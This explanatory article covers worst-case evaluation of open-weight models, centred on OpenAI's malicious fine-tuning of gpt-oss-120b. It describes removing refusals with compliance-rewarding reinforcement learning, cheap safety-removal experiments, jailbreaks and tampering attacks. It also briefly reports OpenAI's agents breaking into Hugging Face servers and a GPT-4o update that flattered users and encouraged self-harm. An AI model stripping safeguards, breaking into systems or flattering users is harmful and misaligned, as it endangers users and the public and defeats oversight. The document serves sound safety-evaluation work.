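# Removing refusals and adding web browsing to test what an attacker could do with a released AI model

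## Why released models are tested in altered form

Before a company releases an AI model, evaluators try to find out how much it could help someone do serious harm. This is harder when the company plans to let people download the model, because they can change it before using it. Some evaluators therefore first train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and train it further in a dangerous field with web access, then measure what the altered version can do. In August 2025, OpenAI published a detailed account of one such test on a model called gpt-oss-120b.

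### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit influences the next. The weights are set during training, when the model produces an output and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are stored in a file. The file for gpt-oss-120b holds about 117 billion weights and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and change that file.

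After pre-training, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data or tasks, which takes far less computing power. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The scoring rule can be anything someone can write down, so the procedure that lets a developer reward correct proofs or working code also lets an attacker reward obedience to a harmful request.

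Models learn in this later training to refuse requests they classify as harmful. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things. This behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry and grammar, and more training can weaken it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

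A model on its own only turns text into text. To look something up, it needs a browsing tool, which is software that runs a search or opens a page and feeds the result back to the model. A program called a scaffold handles such tools, keeps notes and allows repeated attempts. Browsing matters for gpt-oss because the model's knowledge stops at June 2024. OpenAI trained the released model to use a browsing tool and published basic reference software for running one, so someone who downloads the model does not have to build browsing from scratch.

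### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

When a company hosts a model, users send text to its servers and get text back. The company can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account, or change the model at any time. If it publishes the weights, it loses all of these controls over the copies people download.

A developer loses control over filters and monitoring when it releases a model's weights. Casper and colleagues think it worthwhile for developers to ship filters with open-weight models, but the filters run on the user's computer, and the user can switch them off. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation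 and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could see this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies.

A developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Sites that host models can delete a listing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse,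 but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden safeguards this way. Users also get around a hosted model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The difference from a released model is that the host can notice these attempts and respond.

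Many people want open weights because no company controls them. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, researchers can study a model's inner workings, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that its developer never meant for them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its analysis as a suspected attack. In a letter of July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness strengthens defenders and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Whoever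 is right, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, so it needs good evidence before the release.

### What a refusal rate measures

For several years, the evidence on how much harm a released model could do consisted largely of refusal rates. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper on the gpt-oss test, names Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as open-weight releases whose developers estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The paper calls these figures useful but flawed, because they describe the released version of the model, which a determined attacker will not be using.

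OpenAI reports similar figures for gpt-oss-120b. On its older set of forbidden requests, the model produced nothing unsafe in the violent wrongdoing category. When testers wrapped forbidden requests in known jailbreaks, between 97.9 and 99.3 per cent of the answers stayed safe, depending on the category. On a newer and harder set of conversations, only 69 per cent of the answers in the non-violent wrongdoing category were safe. All of these figures matter to someone building a homework helper on gpt-oss, but they describe behaviour chosen by OpenAI, which someone who retrains the model will change.

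Refusals also distort measurements of capability, because a model that refuses to answer a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. An evaluator who tests only the released version can therefore underestimate what the model is able to do, and can also rely on refusals that an attacker could remove.

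Altered models are common enough to be worth testing. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. Once one skilled team alters a model and posts it, people without that skill can download and run it.

Tse and colleagues, of the Beijing developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, conclude that an assessor of an open-weight model should ask what a well-resourced actor could extract from it by fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. OpenAI took much the same position in comments to a United States government agency before it released gpt-oss, saying that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify the model.

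Researchers use the term "tampering" for any such change to a model's weights or inner workings after release. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests set only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. This slightly overstates the case, because a simulated attack also sets only a lower bound, and a better attack might achieve more. The result comes close to an upper bound only if the evaluators worked about as hard, and about as well, as any attacker would.

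### The gpt-oss test in outline

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. While preparing the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model as an attacker would, to find its highest dangerous capability. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, a step called anti-refusal training, which produces a helpful-only model. They also trained one version to be more capable in biology, with web browsing, and another in cybersecurity, with a command line and a browser. OpenAI did not release either version. The company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b to what it calls High capability in either field, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI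 leaders, concluded that even this training had not done so. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

### High capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing routes to harm on that scale. The next level, "Critical", is for a model that presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

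OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is someone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could have achieved with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI is concerned that familiar kinds of attack could become more frequent because people who could not have carried them out before would now be able to.

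A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are of practical use to an attacker. This definition does not mention novices. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in this field to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do.

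A third category, AI self-improvement, covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left it out of the simulated attack because they judged gpt-oss to be far from High in this category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to raise it to that level.

OpenAI cannot deploy a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity until it has safeguards against misuse that sufficiently reduce the risk. For a hosted model, these can include filters, monitoring and account bans, which are lost when a company publishes the weights. An open-weight model rated High would have to rely on whatever protection remains in the weights themselves, so the rating comes close to determining whether OpenAI can publish them.

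These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. When Wallace and colleagues wrote, OpenAI already treated one hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but placed all its models well below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and could no longer rule out Critical for a later model. The company was also rewriting the framework that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

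### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether gpt-oss-120b reaches High is a question about absolute risk, the harm a model could enable, judged against a fixed threshold. Whether it advances what open models can do is a question about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The answers can differ, since a model well above the threshold adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. A model can also be a large advance over anything else available while staying safely below the threshold.

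OpenAI's biology threshold measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison can blur the distinction between absolute and marginal risk, but the threshold is absolute because its baseline date is fixed. When other companies release capable models, a novice's gain over 2021 tools stays the same, while the marginal risk of a new model shrinks.

The argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if its capabilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do very little once the weights are out. But the irreversibility of a release could equally be a reason to give the fixed threshold more weight, since nobody can correct a mistake about it later.

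The main objection to judging a release by its marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose that High corresponded to 80 points on some test, that the best open model scored 60, and that each new release scored three points more than the last. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the seventh release would pass 80. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem. Wallace and colleagues concede it, warning that a series of open releases could reach High or beyond without any clear jump, so they recommend assessing both marginal and absolute risk.

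OpenAI uses the same threshold for High capability in hosted and open models. Tse and colleagues argue instead that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability, measured as released, because more people can access and modify it. Testing the altered model partly addresses this concern, because it measures capability after an attack rather than as released. It doesn't account for how many people will have the weights, or for the developer's inability to see what they do with them.

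## Choosing which attacker to simulate

An evaluator who alters a model before testing it has to decide how far to go. Anyone who can rent a GPU for an evening can make some alterations, while others need a well-funded laboratory. The same model can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on which attacker the evaluator assumes. Evaluators call this assumption a threat model, and it specifies who the attacker is and what skill, money, data and aim they have.

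An evaluator can choose from six settings, ordered roughly from the weakest attacker to the strongest. The evaluator can test the model as released, add prompts that get around its refusals, remove the refusals, give it a browsing tool, train it in the dangerous field, or retrain it on a large scale.

### Six settings and who can reach them

Running gpt-oss-120b as released takes one large graphics processor, or an account with a company that rents them out, and enough skill to follow installation instructions. Someone who then meets a refusal can try a jailbreak at no extra cost, because other people publish prompts that work. Tse and colleagues class both kinds of use under "ordinary users", who rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. A test of the unmodified model suits questions about accidents and casual use, but a test for deliberate misuse should at least include jailbreaks,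 since the same people can use them. When the models that Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss refused questions in one biology test, the team used jailbreaks, or discarded the refusals and asked again.

Removing the refusals takes someone who can fine-tune a model. Tse and colleagues assign this task to "skilled developers" working on a single machine with publicly available tools. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. It also cites a second group that needed only about a hundred training examples. Casper and colleagues think the price may stay low even for models built to resist such attacks, because an attack that takes thousands of training steps may still last only minutes and cost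 tens of dollars. They are less sure whether the need to gather training data could hold attackers back.

More recently, Steph Guerra and her team at RAND, an American research institute, tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra called removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and judged that many capable actors could obtain a highly capable model and do it. She added that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, so her finding is about access to the model's knowledge and doesn't show what anyone could do with it.

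Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. Casper and colleagues, like CBS News, put the number of such models in the thousands. These counts may overstate the number of distinct models, because the same altered model can appear under several listings. They also don't show what users want the models for, which may be nothing worse than violent fiction.

Some people go beyond removing refusals. Casper and colleagues cite text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. So when enough people want a harmful capability, some of them will train a model to have it.

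Browsing comes higher on the ladder because it tends to make a model more capable, but it is easier for an attacker to add than fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, ranks attackers by technical skill and places those who connect a model to outside tools one level below those who change its weights. Someone who has downloaded a helpful-only model can give it web access without any further training. This is even easier with gpt-oss, which was already trained to browse when it was released. Testing a helpful-only gpt-oss offline therefore simulates an attacker who has a model without refusals but cannot set up a browser, which seems an unlikely combination.

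Training the model in a dangerous field is much harder, mainly because of the data. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues could train on puzzles from public hacking competitions. For biology, they combined public datasets with internal ones, including one they had created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and they note that building some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Tse and colleagues expect a "professional team" to manage full fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also point out that training a model for ordinary science or security work could produce a dangerous capability as a by-product, even if whoever trains it intends no harm.

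Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise just to run that the risk of malicious retraining comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Gpt-oss-120b has less of this protection than bigger models because it fits on a single processor.

The most demanding option is large-scale retraining, such as a long new round of pre-training on specialist material. An attacker at this level would be one of Tse and colleagues' "well-resourced actors", with expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own. Wallace and colleagues did not simulate this, but they have some indirect evidence on whether it would help. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. If the missing data mattered, o4-mini should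 have done better on biology after both models had gone through anti-refusal training, but it didn't. Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer that an attacker may not get quick gains by restoring such data. However, halving a dataset is a mild change, so the result is weak evidence about what a company could achieve by adding a large body of laboratory records never used to train a model.

### OpenAI's attacker

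Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect data in the dangerous field and has a large computing budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars). They can train gpt-oss substantially further, but they lack the expertise and computing power to pre-train and post-train a model of that level from scratch.

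OpenAI then simulated this attacker using its most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning and the same training software that it uses for its reasoning models. The training data included material from Deep Research, OpenAI's product for long web investigations. Few outsiders could match these resources, so the simulated attacker probably had better methods and data than the one described above. Wallace and colleagues did this deliberately, to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do. They expected improvements in particular high-risk areas. They did not expect dramatic gains in general ability, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release.

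A threat model for biology should describe two people, one who alters the model and one who uses it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a model would help novices, but no novice could carry out the training that Wallace and colleagues simulated. A novice could, however, use a model that someone more skilled had altered. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction more important than any single type of attacker. A professional team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model, and ordinary users can then run it. The first person's skill limits how capable the altered model becomes, while the second person's lack of skill determines how much help they need from it. Wallace and colleagues describe only the first person in any detail.

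### What training from scratch would cost

According to the paper, OpenAI's attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's model card. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for training AI models.

A seven-figure budget can be anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. Dividing by 2.1 million hours gives the highest hourly price at which the budget would still pay for the whole run:

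- with $1 million, about $0.48 an hour;
- with $5 million, about $2.38 an hour;
- with $10 million, about $4.76 an hour.

Zhang puts the purchase price of an H100 at roughly $40,000. If the processor runs without a break for three years, or 26,280 hours, the hardware alone costs about $1.52 an hour, which comes to about $3.2 million for the full training run. A rental price would also have to cover electricity, buildings, networking and the owner's profit. If these doubled the price, the run would cost about $6.4 million. The three years and the doubling are assumptions, but $10 million would be enough unless the price reached about three times the bare hardware cost.

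The attacker would have to rent processors rather than buy them. Finishing the run in 90 days takes about 970 processors working at once, and buying that many would cost about $39 million.

An attacker at the upper end of OpenAI's range could probably afford the computing for a training run like the one that produced gpt-oss-120b, but an attacker with $1 million could not. If the threat model is meant to cover the whole range, its attacker must differ from a developer in something other than computing power.

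Part of the answer is that the price of one training run leaves out the experiments and failures that come before it. Another part is that someone has to collect, clean and filter the pre-training text, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Casper and colleagues note that a filtering mistake may show up only at the end of a long run, and the developer may then have to start again. A company with a large budget can afford to, but an attacker who has spent $6 million of a $9 million budget cannot. The rest is experience in designing a model and keeping hundreds of processors working together for months. OpenAI's threat model already assumes an attacker with strong skills in the later stages of training, so the attacker would mostly lack knowledge of pre-training. That is a real barrier, but it is harder to measure than a budget,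 and an organisation can overcome it by hiring the right people.

Zhang classifies attackers partly by budget, placing large-scale malicious fine-tuning at $1 million to $10 million and pre-training of frontier models above $10 million. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the $10 million line seems too high if it covers only the final training run, but more reasonable if it also covers salaries and failed attempts.

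It still makes sense to stop at this kind of attacker, because an organisation that can build a model like gpt-oss gains less from the release. It does save the millions it would have spent on building the basic model, and can spend them on specialist training instead.

The budget also leaves out some people who mean no harm. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and asked the company to state its assumptions about computing power, expertise and data. In a note to its published review, METR says nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example, which would fall outside the threat model, is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights.

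In this example, the start-up would supply the money, laboratory data and expertise. The person who eventually misuses the model would need only to download it and perhaps run a cheap round of anti-refusal training. OpenAI's threat model includes the possibility that useful training can create dangerous capabilities, but it covers such training only up to the assumed budget, which a firm with ordinary commercial funding could exceed.

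### Guidance on choosing settings

Developers differ widely in how specifically they describe attackers. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers as they stood in April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cybersecurity. Others use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, which builds AI for programming, gives the most concrete description: a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang also notes that major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over what happens after a release.

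Zhang's remedy is a form that developers would fill in before testing. It describes the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, existing equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels with observable criteria. The levels for money, for example, are divided at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and those for time range from less than a day to more than six months. As with the plans that medical researchers register before a trial, committing to an attacker in advance would prevent developers from picking a convenient one after seeing the scores.

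Two of Zhang's examples show why the separate attributes matter. One is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, with less than $1,000, access to a university laboratory and several months to spare. The other is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million, rented infrastructure and about a week. Zhang would test the model differently for each, though both might count as moderately capable. The microbiologist already has most of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model helps such a person plan. The criminals know little about their targets, so Zhang would test whether the model can supply the missing knowledge over several sessions. The number of attempts a test allows also depends on the attacker, and may range from five for someone with little time to a hundred for someone with money and patience.

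The form is useful for reading OpenAI's threat model, which specifies the attacker's skill, equipment and money. The attacker can also collect specialist data, which implies some knowledge of the field. The threat model omits the size of the attacker's organisation and the time available. Omitting time is probably more serious, because a team with a year could collect better data and retrain after each disappointing result.

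The form also has two weaknesses for this purpose. Its "expert" level of technical skill covers everyone who changes a model's weights, so it doesn't distinguish between removing refusals for $200 and pre-training a model from scratch, a difference that OpenAI's threat model depends on. Each form describes only one attacker, so an evaluator would need two forms to represent a skilled team that alters a model and a novice who downloads it.

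Tse and colleagues give simpler advice for open weights. They say developers must test a model under adversarial fine-tuning before release, with a well-resourced actor in mind. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a lighter process. This seems sensible, but a developer has to test a model before it knows how capable the model is, including how much its score would rise with further training.

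Fine-tuning is only one way to change a model, and in their frameworks for open-weight risk, Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both call for testing other methods too. They list much the same ones, including steering (changing the model's internal activity while it runs), pruning (removing some of its weights), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), merging (combining several models) and distillation (training one model on another's output). Casper and colleagues observe that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although experiments have shown that other changes can also damage a model's safety. They concede that nobody can test everything, because even a standard fine-tuning attack has too many variants and nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant.

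A developer can shorten the list of methods by asking what each would change. Every method that might break the safeguards is relevant to testing how well they hold. But if the aim is to measure how capable the model becomes without them, a second or third way of removing refusals adds little once one has worked, so the evaluator should concentrate on changes that could add capability, such as specialist training, merging with another specialist model, or learning from a stronger one. Quantisation matters because it lets the model run on cheaper hardware, so more people can use whatever capability it has. Wallace and colleagues studied capability and concentrated on reinforcement learning. In cybersecurity they also briefly tried training on worked examples and improving the scaffold, and found both minimally effective.

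Developers had adopted little of this guidance by early 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models and compared them with what developers reported for 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four practices they checked, and most met none.

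### The strongest attacker or the likeliest one

One reason to simulate a very strong attacker is that a single expensive test covers many cheaper attacks. If a team with OpenAI's methods and data cannot bring the model to a dangerous level, a weaker team using similar methods probably can't either. The test also has to hold for attackers who become more capable after the release, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, gives a reason to expect that they will. It argues that as AI agents get better at engineering, they can help an attacker do the technical work of getting round a safeguard, which leaves mostly the cost as an obstacle.

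A few past attackers have had large budgets. Zhang cites an estimate that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, well above the budget OpenAI assumed. Such groups are rare, but catastrophic-risk testing exists largely to cover cases like this.

The case for simulating the likeliest attacker is that most people who want to do harm have neither millions of dollars nor an excellent machine-learning team. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, though they also worry about the few who are highly motivated. Zhang cites Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost only about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. If a test assumes a much better-resourced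 attacker and produces an alarming score, the developer may withhold a useful model because of an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

The figures on terrorist plots are weaker evidence than they look because they predate useful language models and mostly show what attackers spent on the plots they chose. They also leave out what an attacker can get for free. Someone with $50,000 can easily pay to remove a model's refusals and connect it to the web, and can download a better altered version if somebody else has paid for it. The most likely attacker may have little money or skill and still have a model that a well-funded, expert team produced.

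The two approaches differ less in cybersecurity. Some of the advanced attackers who most concern Wallace and colleagues in that field already have budgets of the size OpenAI assumed. Zhang cites a report that the ransomware group Conti spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. Simulating a well-funded team is therefore a fairly ordinary choice in cybersecurity but a more cautious one in biology, where it rests on the possibility that skilled people will pass their altered models on to others.

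One can always imagine an attacker with more money, so "strongest conceivable" needs a limit in both fields. A workable limit is the strongest attacker who would still gain a lot from the release, which is close to where OpenAI drew its line. The developer should also report the results of weaker attacks. These matter less for the decision if the model stays below the threshold after the strongest attack. If it crosses the threshold, they show whether a $200 alteration is enough to make the model dangerous or whether it takes a million-dollar one, and therefore how many people could do it.

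## Removing refusals and checking the result

The $200 alteration and the million-dollar one both begin with removing the model's refusals. An evaluator who imitates this step needs a model that answers every question in the test and is as capable as before. These aims can conflict because refusals and knowledge share the same weights, so training that weakens one may damage the other. An evaluator who damages the model will report a lower score than a careful attacker could reach.

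### How OpenAI did it

Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe requests after the extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. With some adjustment, this training can also preserve the model's performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the process to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT Agent.

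Earlier researchers mostly removed refusals by training a model to imitate compliant answers. Reinforcement learning may disturb a model less, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating examples. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its model card, saying that its training software preserves the model's reasoning behaviour while adding new capabilities.

GPQA suits this check because the released model can't have refused many of its questions, having got 80.1 per cent right on one version of the test. A large fall in the score after anti-refusal training would therefore point to lost ability. GPQA is less useful for checking the version that OpenAI later trained in biology, because its training data included GPQA's biology questions.

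### How refusals hide ability

Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. The score is then

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answering.

Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of the questions and gets 60 per cent of the others right. It scores 0.7 × 60, or 42 per cent. If an evaluator removes the refusals without damaging the model, the score rises to 60 per cent, although the model has learned nothing. If removing them also lowers accuracy by ten points, the score is 50 per cent. The evaluator sees a rise of eight points and may conclude that the procedure worked, but the test now understates the risk by ten points.

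| Version of the model | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Refusals removed, no damage | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Refusals removed, 10 points lost | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusals removed, 18 points lost | 0% | 42% | 42% |

In the last row the damage exactly cancels the benefit, so the evaluator could easily conclude that refusals had never hidden any of the model's ability. This happens whenever the model loses the same fraction of its accuracy as the fraction of questions it used to refuse (here 30 per cent). If it had refused only 5 per cent of the questions, losing more than 5 per cent of its accuracy would leave it scoring lower than the released version.

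Correcting the score by division, without retraining the model, assumes that the refused questions are as easy as the answered ones. If the model answers 70 per cent of the questions and scores 42 per cent overall, dividing 42 by 0.7 gives a corrected score of 60 per cent. But if it would get only 40 per cent of the refused questions right, its full score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40, or 54 per cent. Questions that trigger refusals tend to be more hazardous, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be equally difficult.

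Under this formula, a developer could also make a model look safer without changing its capabilities. If extra safety training raised the refusal rate in the example from 30 to 60 per cent, the score would fall from 42 to 24 per cent. Casper and colleagues worry about this incentive and argue that the lack of standard tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

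### Where refusals affected the gpt-oss scores

The extreme case is Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on it because it refused to answer. Dividing the score by the share of questions answered cannot correct for this, because accuracy can't be measured when a model refuses every question. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions.

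Gryphon was the only main biology test on which the released model refused a substantial share of the questions. OpenAI found no refusals on ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. The released model never refused on the cybersecurity tests either. According to the formula, anti-refusal training could add little or nothing to the scores on these other tests.

Removing refusals matters more to a real attacker than to most of the scores, because most of the tests are proxy evaluations. The questions in these tests, such as why a routine laboratory procedure failed, require skills that a harmful project would also need, but a model has no reason to refuse them. A real attacker has to ask for the harmful thing itself.

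Cybersecurity results from 2026 suggest that this isn't limited to gpt-oss. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models 1,290 cybersecurity tasks each. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. If the refused tasks were of ordinary difficulty, even ten refusals would reduce a model's successes by less than 1 per cent. Some closed models refused more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of 157 lower-risk requests to demonstrate an attack and 35 of 273 higher-risk ones, or about 13 per cent, which is enough to distort a score.

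### Why evaluators retrain

Jailbreaks are quicker than retraining and need no access to the weights. But even when a jailbreak gets a model to answer, it can make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Answers to harmful questions are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless ones, such as school mathematics problems with known solutions. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before it learned to refuse.

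Every jailbreak got past the refusals of the models that had learned to refuse mathematics, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 92 per cent. After a loss of that size, a model that had solved 90 of 100 problems would solve about 7. Jailbreaks with similar success at getting answers did very different amounts of damage. Those that substantially rewrote the request did the most, while some others did very little. Nikolić and colleagues count accuracy only over the questions a model answered, so the loss they report is a fall in the second term of the formula above. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had stopped refusing would miss this loss.

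This affects the comparison between gpt-oss and the other models on Gryphon. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, and got past the other models' refusals with jailbreaks or by asking again. Asking again shouldn't make the answers worse, because the question stays the same. If the jailbreaks made them worse, the other models' scores are too low, and gpt-oss looks more advanced relative to them than it was.

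Retraining also tends to recover more hidden ability than prompting does. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two approaches on versions of a small Llama 3 model from Meta that had been trained to forget biology knowledge with possible uses in weapons. They made 64 of these versions by using eight methods of forgetting and saving copies at eight stages of each, and they added one that another team had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that used only prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. The test was a set of multiple-choice biology questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

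The original model scored 70 per cent. The most successful copy from each forgetting method scored between 24 and 32 per cent, so the knowledge appeared to be gone. The best prompt attack raised these scores only to between 27 and 39 per cent. Tampering brought seven of the eight copies back to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth resisted better, reaching only 36 per cent, but its training had damaged its ability to write fluently.

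The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives an evaluator a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract from it, including unpublished prompts.

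Tampering results also help to predict how well prompt attacks will work. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of the variation that the predictions accounted for (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about 59 to 69 per cent. The gain is modest, but it gives developers of closed models a reason to run tampering tests too.

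The experiment is limited as evidence about refusals because all the models descend from one small Llama model and most of the work concerns forgotten knowledge rather than refusals to share it. Che and colleagues also repeated the comparison on nine versions of the model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of one method reliably predicts the success of the other. Success at recovering answers on the main biology test was also a poor predictor of performance on a second biology test from the Institute, so an evaluator can't assume that a result on one set of questions carries over to another.

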